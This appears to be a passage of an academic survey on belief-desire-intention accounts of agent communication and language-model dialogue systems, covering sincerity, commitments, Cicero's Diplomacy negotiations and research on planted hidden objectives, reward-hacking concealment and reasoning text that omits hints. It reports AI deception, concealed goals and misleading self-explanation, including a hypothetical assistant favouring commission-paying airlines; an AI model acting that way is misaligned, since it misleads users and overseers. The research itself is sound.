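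It is hard to establish from outside that an agent meets the condition. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that most applications involve autonomous agents of different designs, whose beliefs and intentions "cannot be uniformly determined". Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treats this as a testing problem, which he first raised in 1998. He asks how anyone can determine whether a program follows the rules of a language it supposedly implements. A tester would normally try to prove that the program meets its specification. Here the specification is that the sender believes what it says, and Wooldridge argues that nobody understands how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to programs in general.

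FIPA's own standard makes the difficulty worse because it lets an agent's goals be implicit. A BDI agent may hold its goals as explicit entries, but the goals of an ordinary Java program may exist only in the assumptions behind it, which leaves a tester no entry to look up. Jason agents are easier to examine, but an entry such as `cheapest(aldair)` proves little if none of the agent's plans use it. A customer talking to the assistant can't examine any of this, so the objection is much more serious for users than for developers who can read the program.

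Wooldridge's solution is to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that he defines by the states a program can be in. Two states of the whole system look the same to program i if i has the same values in memory and has reached the same point in its code. In slightly simplified notation,

    Kᵢφ holds in state g  iff  φ holds in every state g′ that looks the same to i

Suppose the flight assistant tells a customer that a flight is full whenever its variable `seats` is 0. If the flight is full in every state that looks the same to the assistant as the current one, the assistant knows that it is full. But if news of cancellations takes a minute to arrive, `seats` may be 0 while a seat is free. The assistant then doesn't know that the flight is full, so it breaks the rule by saying so, even when the flight is in fact full. The rule is stricter than FIPA's because nobody can know something false,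 so even an honest mistake breaks it.

A developer can check whether a program has this knowledge without finding anything in it labelled as a belief, but the language cannot express a goal. The closest equivalent is a message called `commit`, with which an agent guarantees to perform an action before some condition becomes true. To use it properly, the agent must know that it will perform the action in time. A developer could try to prove this about the flight assistant, but the proof would cover what the assistant will do, not why the company wants it done. Wooldridge offers the language as a proof of concept and demonstrates it on a simple system.

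### Public commitments

The other proposal was to stop defining messages by what the sender believes or intends. *Grounding and the expression of belief* (Gaudou, Herzig and Longin, 2006) describes this approach as considering only what is public in a dialogue and treating messages as creating commitments. Suppose the flight assistant says, "I will show you the cheapest flight first." If it then shows the Aldair flight first, a customer who finds the cheaper Coralwing fare can show that it broke its commitment, without knowing anything about its plans. "I want to find you the cheapest flight" would give her much less to check, since the assistant could reply that it had tried.

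Commitments would therefore reveal the effect of the commission only if the company had promised something that the order of its plans violated. "I will find you a flight" promises nothing about price, so the assistant would keep that promise by offering Aldair.

Gaudou and colleagues object that the logic of commitment was still not entirely clear, and that a theory limited to commitments often has to reintroduce private mental states, particularly to describe how an agent decides what to do. *Combining mental attitudes and public facts in an ACL semantics* puts the second point more strongly, calling commitments "completely unrelated to the agents' reasoning". If that is right, commitments cannot explain why an assistant made a promise or why it broke one. The same paper says most agent communication languages had moved to commitments, but *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication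 Language* notes that the most widely used ones, especially FIPA's, still defined messages by beliefs and intentions. It accepts that observers can fully verify commitments, but agrees that researchers had not yet formalized them well enough.

Gaudou and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to record what agents have publicly expressed, whether or not they meant it. They call information grounded for a group when its members have publicly expressed and accepted it. If agent i tells group I that A is true, the result is

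    G_I G_i A

which means that it is grounded for the group that i believes A. For a single agent, G means ordinary belief. The formula can be true even if i was lying, so the record does not depend on sincerity.

In their example, agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart. It tells agent 1 in private that agent 2 is not smart. Agent 2 then joins the conversation, and agent 0 tells them both that agent 2 is smart:

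    G_{0} smart2                what agent 0 privately believes
    G_{0,1} G_{0} ¬smart2       what it has told agent 1
    G_{0,1,2} G_{0} smart2      what it has told agents 1 and 2

All of these can be true together. Agent 1 has heard both statements and can show that they conflict, but it cannot tell from the conversation which one was a lie, or whether agent 0 changed its mind between them. The first line would settle this, but only agent 0's records contain it. Similarly, if a travel company's assistant recommended Aldair to one customer as the cheapest airline and to another as the most comfortable but expensive one, the company's chat logs could reveal the conflict but not the commission.

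### Intentions that change after the announcement

A system can also mislead someone by changing its plans. Suppose Eva tells a user that it will book her an appointment for nine on Monday, then drops the intention because someone else has taken the slot. Its announcement was sincere, but the user will be wrong about its intentions until it tells her. Here Eva follows joint intention theory, which requires it to inform her when something they both intend has become impossible.

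Without such a requirement, the other party may not find out. FIPA defines a message called `cancel`, with which an agent withdraws a request:

    <i, cancel(j, a)>  ≡  <i, disconfirm(j, IᵢDone(a))>

The sender tells the receiver that it no longer intends the receiver to do action a. An agent could use `disconfirm` in the same way to withdraw an announcement about its own actions. These definitions specify what the messages mean and when an agent may send them, but they do not require an agent to send one each time it drops an intention.

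Eva's records would help to distinguish a change of plan from a lie. It keeps its utterances in chronological order, and it keeps track of the intentions it has dropped as well as those it still has. If the records also include the times at which it formed and dropped each intention, an auditor can compare these with the time of the announcement:

| Order of events | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Formed, announced, dropped | The announcement was true, and the plan later changed |
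| Formed, dropped, announced | The announcement was already false |
| Announced, never formed | The announcement was false |

A system that reconsiders its whole plan every few seconds can announce its intentions truthfully and still abandon most of them, so the first result does not prove that the user could have relied on the announcement.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, raised this problem in practice when it played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once, with no rule that they keep their promises. Cicero was not a BDI agent, but it had a planner that chose moves for itself and the player it was addressing, and a language model that wrote a message to fit those moves. The planner ran again as negotiations continued, so a message could match the plan at the time but not the moves Cicero eventually made. Its designers maintained that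 it never set out to betray an ally, although its plans sometimes changed.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a later survey of deception by AI systems. In one of their examples, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. A change of mind would explain this only if Cicero had given up the invasion before it wrote to England. A log of the planner's output at that moment would show whether Cicero still planned to invade.

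Even if every message had matched Cicero's current plan, the messages would have been of limited use to the other players. Cicero's planned moves could change at any time before the turn ended, unlike the settled intentions Bratman and colleagues described. An ally could therefore learn from an accurate message only what Cicero would do if negotiations ended at that point.

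## Language models described by beliefs, desires and intentions

An auditor could compare Cicero's messages with its planner's output, but many newer dialogue systems have no separate planner. Instead, a language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, both selects the system's actions and writes its messages. Developers steer the model with a prompt, the text it receives before it produces any output. Such a system can still have a BDI structure if the developers write beliefs, desires and intentions into the prompt as sentences, or have the model write them down before it replies. NatBDI also stored its goals as sentences, but a separate program used them to select a plan. When the whole structure is in a prompt, only the model determines what effect each sentence has.

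### Putting the structure into words

In *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), language models play people who are deciding whether to adopt a new technology. The simulation produces each action by the rule

    Act <- BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M)

B, D and I are the simulated person's beliefs, desires and intentions, S describes their position in society, and M is their memory. A belief may concern the person's education or what has just happened, and a desire may be to master the technology or to win the family's recognition. The function f is a language model that turns all this into an action.

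The rule resembles one pass through the AgentSpeak cycle but is much less informative. An AgentSpeak interpreter tests each context condition separately, so a developer can see in a log that the robot refused the beer because `over_limit(owner)` was true. Here a developer knows all of f's inputs and its output, but not which inputs led to that output.

Developers can also have the model fill in the records itself. *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) does this with a prompt that defines belief, desire and intention much as BDI researchers do. The model plays a character in a conversation and generates several possible sets of one belief, one desire and one intention that could lie behind what the character said. It therefore infers these from its own character's words, as any listener could, whereas Eva would look up the goal from which it had planned the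 utterance.

### Conv-BDI

Walker and colleagues designed Conv-BDI, the framework behind the hospital assistant that withheld a diagnosis, to describe all kinds of conversational systems, from those built on handwritten rules to those built on language models. It adds a purpose, guidelines and a fuller account of actions to the usual beliefs, desires and intentions. A guideline can be as loose as "be friendly" or as exact as a format for the output. An action serves an intention, and its result may change the system's beliefs and so affect what it does next.

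Walker and colleagues no longer consider a fixed plan library necessary, or even desirable, because a language model can pursue one intention with many different sentences. They describe using control signals instead. The system chooses an action that suits its current intention and puts it in the prompt, along with the relevant beliefs, to guide the next utterance. If a program outside the model chooses the action, it can log what each utterance was meant to achieve, but not whether the model followed the guidance.

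Intentions are weaker in Conv-BDI than in Cohen and Levesque's theory. If a user wants a train ticket and a hotel room, the system has two desires, and its intention is the one it is working on. Walker and colleagues recognize that the system has to keep track of its intention as circumstances change, but they give no formal conditions for dropping one.

They apply the framework to seven published systems. Hidden Information State is a statistical system, Iris helps with data science, and MOSS and AutoTOD help users find restaurants, among other things. Perkoff and colleagues built an assistant that talks like a teacher. Generative BST and a system by Bae and colleagues chat about anything. The table shows which components each system represents explicitly, at least in part:

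| System | Purpose | Guidelines | Beliefs | Desires or intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Information State (2006) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Iris (2018) | No | No | Yes | No |
| MOSS (2020) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generative BST (2021) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bae and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AutoTOD (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perkoff and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

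All seven systems store beliefs, and four store desires or intentions. The framework counts conversation history as a belief, and a system could hardly converse without it, so it is unsurprising that all seven qualify. The three systems with a purpose are also the three most recent. Seven hand-picked systems cannot establish a trend, but one is plausible because developers usually begin prompts by describing the model's role.

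AutoTOD's prompt states objectives in sentences that the system could quote. It describes an assistant that helps users with complex tasks and specializes in travel guidance in Cambridge, lists the tasks, and includes the rule that the assistant should ask for more constraints if a search returns too many restaurants. If a user asked why AutoTOD had asked for her price range, the prompt would contain a good answer. Any desires that Generative BST has from training are in its network's parameters. These are objectives in the wide sense, but the system has no sentence to quote, and its developers can change them only by retraining it.

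Another of the prompts shows that a written goal can be only loosely connected to the system that receives it. The developers of ESCoT, an emotional-support system, ask a model to act as a therapist and then write both sides of a dialogue of at least 40 turns between the therapist and the person seeking help. The desire to comfort someone therefore belongs to a character in a script, and the model also invents the other character's distress.

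Walker and colleagues report no experiment, and they say that live tests of different purposes and guidelines are still needed. Their table lists the components that somebody has written down, but it provides no evidence about whether changing a component would change what the system says.

### A vocabulary for mental states

A developer who wants to query a system's records needs them in a more regular form than free sentences. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, provide a formal vocabulary of 22 classes and 71 relations. Its central relations link the classes like this:

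    belief     motivates  desire
    intention  fulfils    desire
    intention  specifies  plan
    plan       addresses  goal

Zuppiroli and colleagues designed the vocabulary for answering 18 questions, such as which beliefs motivated a desire, what justifies an intention, and which mental states were valid at a given time. An auditor would need an answer to the last of these to check whether Eva had dropped an intention before announcing it. They deliberately allow an agent to have incompatible intentions and leave it to the reasoning program to detect the conflict. This departs from Bratman's view that intentions rule out options that conflict with them.

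OpenAI's model GPT-4o was tested with and without the ontology in its prompt, using everyday to-do items with a place and time attached. In nine tests the model had to find contradictions. The ontology helped in two, and in the other seven the model reached the same conclusions without it. In one of the two, the model recognized with either prompt that nobody can check into a hotel while at home, but it objected to buying water filters at work only when it had the ontology. Counting this as a success is questionable, because people can order water filters while at work.

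In four further tests, GPT-4o had to write records in the new vocabulary. One scenario began with a notification that someone called Ghadeh had requested 250 dollars. The model wrote that this event led to a belief, the belief to a desire to pay her, and the desire to an intention to pay. This chain looks like a good basis for an explanation, except that the published record also lists the intention as a trigger of the process that produced it. A program that queried the record for the process's trigger would therefore get two answers, one of them circular.

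GPT-4o was also describing an imaginary agent, and no payment depended on what it wrote. The same vocabulary can affect actions more directly in SEMAS, a rule-based platform that Zuppiroli and colleagues also discuss, where a belief triggers a rule that produces actions. They call the language-model experiment a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it does not fully separate the effect of the ontology from that of rewording the prompt.

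### Guessing someone else's goals

Language models have done well on some tests that involve beliefs, desires and intentions, but these tests are mostly about other people's mental states. In Eva's terms, they measure how well a system builds a user model, not how well it reports its own goals.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 525 dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another. In their example, Bob wants Alice to join a tour of a botanical garden, while Alice would rather go shopping. The results for GPT-4o, when it answered without writing out its reasoning, were:

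| Question about | GPT-4o | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persuader's desire | 98.75% | 100% | 50% |
| The other person's desire | 50.10% | 84.62% | 33.33% |
| The persuader's intention | 46.02% | 78.02% | 16.67% |
| The other person's intention | 88.78% | 94.50% | 25% |

Bob wants the same thing throughout, so his desire is easy to identify. Alice wavers, and GPT-4o had much more trouble identifying what she wanted. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on desires like hers to 68.72%. The human figures come from three graduate students. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied most of the answer key for the two hardest rows, so some of GPT-4o's errors may be disagreements between the two models.

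Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, used real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising, and set 14 models two tasks. In the first, a model read part of a conversation and chose the best description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the second, it saw only a description of these states, without the conversation, and had to choose which of four continuations fitted them. Chance was 25% for both. The ranges below cover the three kinds of conversation:

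| Model | Inferring the states | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93–94% | 6–13% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can label mental states but cannot use them to forecast what people will do. The forecasting task was solvable, since a professional counsellor answered all 20 sampled questions correctly. But GPT-4.1 scored far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so something about the wrong options, which GPT-4o had written to resemble the right one, must have led the models to choose them. When the researchers replaced those options with continuations from unrelated conversations, GPT-4.1 scored between 64% and 91%.

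Yadav and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning, with the answer letters masked, to a weaker model, Mistral 24B. Mistral's score on the counselling conversations rose from about 6% to 60%, whereas GPT-5's reasoning raised it to only 7%. The researchers infer that Gemini has a transferable way of reasoning about people. A simpler explanation may be that Mistral followed each model's reasoning to its conclusion, since the masked text still went through the options and eliminated them. GPT-5's reasoning would then have helped little because its conclusions were usually wrong.

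Better inferences about a partner could still make a system more helpful. Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind* that using such information can improve small models' replies. But a system could answer every question about Alice and Bob correctly and be unable to state any of its own objectives. Eva had the opposite problem when it misjudged the nurse's goal.

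### Changing the written goal

If a model writes down a belief or goal before acting, researchers can change the text and see whether the action changes too. *TriEx* (2026) describes such an experiment with language models that play games. On each turn, a model writes its action, a brief explanation and a few numbers that represent its beliefs. When the researchers altered the numbers, the models' choices shifted in the expected direction. The written beliefs therefore had some influence on the models' choices, unlike the payment record. The experiment tested only beliefs, and written goals might have more or less influence.

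*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks in which a model writes an intermediate structure and then gives an answer. The researchers alter part of a correct structure or fix an incorrect one, and an answer that really depends on the structure should change to match the edit. If a language model ran the flight assistant, a tester could easily do the same by changing its written goal from finding the cheapest flight to finding the fastest. If the assistant kept offering the Aldair flight whatever the fares and flight times, the written goal would not be what produced the offer.

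Language models may also only partly follow the instructions in their prompts. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studies computer-use agents, language models that operate a computer for someone, and their tendency to continue a task when the context should make them stop. Some of its tasks contain contradictory goals, and others tempt the agent to make unfounded assumptions. Adding a prompt intended to make the agents attend to context reduced this tendency, but GPT-4.1 still showed it in 52.1% of cases on average, OpenAI's o4-mini in 78.8%, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B in 83.3%. After one of these failures, an agent asked for its instructions could have quoted the relevant one perfectly and still given the user a false idea of what had governed its behaviour.

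Developers can make a written goal more binding by enforcing it outside the model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs to a system's memory and intentions to its structured plans and queued tool calls, and proposes three controls. A filter controls which candidate goals may become intentions, perhaps after a feasibility check or a person's approval. A monitor checks whether the conditions for the plan still hold. A third policy sets when the system must reconsider, which addresses the problem Bratman and colleagues raised about reopening settled plans too often or too seldom. A goal that passes through such a filter has at least affected which actions the program allows.

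The stored goal still has to be described accurately. Some researchers put a BDI agent's "mind state" into a prompt and have a language model answer users' questions about the agent. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) discusses a similar method for behaviour trees, another way of organizing a robot's decisions, and notes that the model's explanation is not guaranteed to match the robot's reasoning. In a user study it cites, people found these explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than ones made from templates.

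### Asking about an objective learned in training

Training can also give a model an objective that appears in no prompt, so there is no sentence stating it that researchers could edit. They can study such objectives by training a known one into a model and then asking the model about it.

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated preferences. One model might give a lot of weight to natural light in a flat and very little to noise. The training examples contained only choices, but the models' reports of how much weight they gave each feature correlated with the actual weights at about 0.5. Further training on reporting their weights raised the correlation to about 0.75, and the improvement carried over to decisions that this training had not covered. These weights resemble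 the preferences that Winikoff and colleagues stored for Jo and his coffee, except that the model had no written record of them to look up.

The models in that experiment had no reason to hide their preferences. In the same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting supposed flaws in the program that graded its answers, and not to admit this. One supposed flaw was that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know the model's objective then tried to find it. The three that succeeded could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

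Training can also make models more likely to disclose their objectives. Chloe Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes when asked, then gave them tasks whose instructions included a second, secret objective and questioned them about it. The trained models' answers scored 0.98 for revealing whether there was a secret objective, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Without the training, the score was 0. However, the models could read the secret objective in their instructions, and a tendency left behind by training may be harder to recognize.

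OpenAI researchers tried a more general version in December 2025. They trained a GPT-5 model to follow each answer with a report on whether it had kept to its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty, regardless of the answer's quality. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. As with the other experiments, the researchers could calculate this figure only because they knew what the model should have admitted, so they could not check reports in the same way for an objective that nobody planted or suspects.

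### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may be an incomplete record of their beliefs and intentions. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking models multiple-choice questions twice, once with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether it was mentioned in the written reasoning. It was mentioned in 25% of such cases on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the remaining cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the answer but not the probable reason the model chose it.

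A model can easily use a hint like this without writing anything down. Later that year, the research organization METR repeated the test with hints that a model could use only by working through several steps, and the written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. Reasoning text is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple bias, such as the flight assistant's preference for airlines that pay commission. The models in both tests are more than a year old, and newer models may mention hints more or less often.

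### Whether language models have intentions

All these experiments concern objectives in the wide sense. Whether a language model can have an intention is more controversial. Gatti and colleagues, the designers of ChatBDI, hold that language models "are not even speakers because they lack goals and intentions". Walker and colleagues cite Rosen and Dale (2024), who similarly observe that language models lack illocutionary intent as people have it. A person with such an intent says something expecting to change the world. Someone who says "I'll book you a table" expects to affect what the listener believes and to become responsible for a booking. A language model may produce the same words because they are a likely continuation of the conversation. If nothing afterwards keeps track of the booking, there is no commitment of the kind Cohen and Levesque described.

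Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2025 that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They think we should start from what these systems evidently do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and accept what this implies about their minds. In their view, facts about how the systems predict text do not refute this, just as facts about neurons do not refute the claim that people have intentions. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein were more cautious in 2024. They found good evidence that language models represent the world internally, but judged the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

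Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a dialogue model is best understood as playing a role. On this view, the therapist in the ESCoT prompt has intentions in the way a character in a play does, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to the model that writes the lines. This account works very well for a model that writes both sides of a conversation. It is less satisfying when the character can send a payment, because the money leaves the account whether the character or the model intended to send it.

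Part of the disagreement is about what the word "model" covers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the system's state. A harness could keep "book a table" on a list, show it to the model at every step, and remove it only when the restaurant confirms. The combined system may then behave as if it had a persistent goal, even if the model alone is committed to nothing. A tester could check this behaviour against the clauses of Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal by telling the system that the restaurant has closed for good, or that the user no longer wants to eat there, and seeing whether it stops trying to book. Even if the system passed perfectly, a sceptic could deny that it expects anything, and Cohen and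 Galescu left the same question open for Eva.

The dispute is more practical for engineers. Bădică and colleagues observe that developers are reinterpreting BDI concepts for language models rather than discarding them. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) are more worried. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, they warn of "eliminativism", a tendency to treat beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary once a language model can do the task, and argue that this weakens the design of larger systems. Their argument requires only that engineers can build and check a system better when its goals are represented separately, whether or not language models have minds.

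A user can be misled even if the philosophical question remains unsettled. Suppose the flight assistant runs on a language model that learned in training to favour airlines paying a high commission. If the user asked about its goals, it might reply that it is only a language model and has none. Many philosophers would agree, but the reply would still give her a false impression of why she was looking at the Aldair flight.
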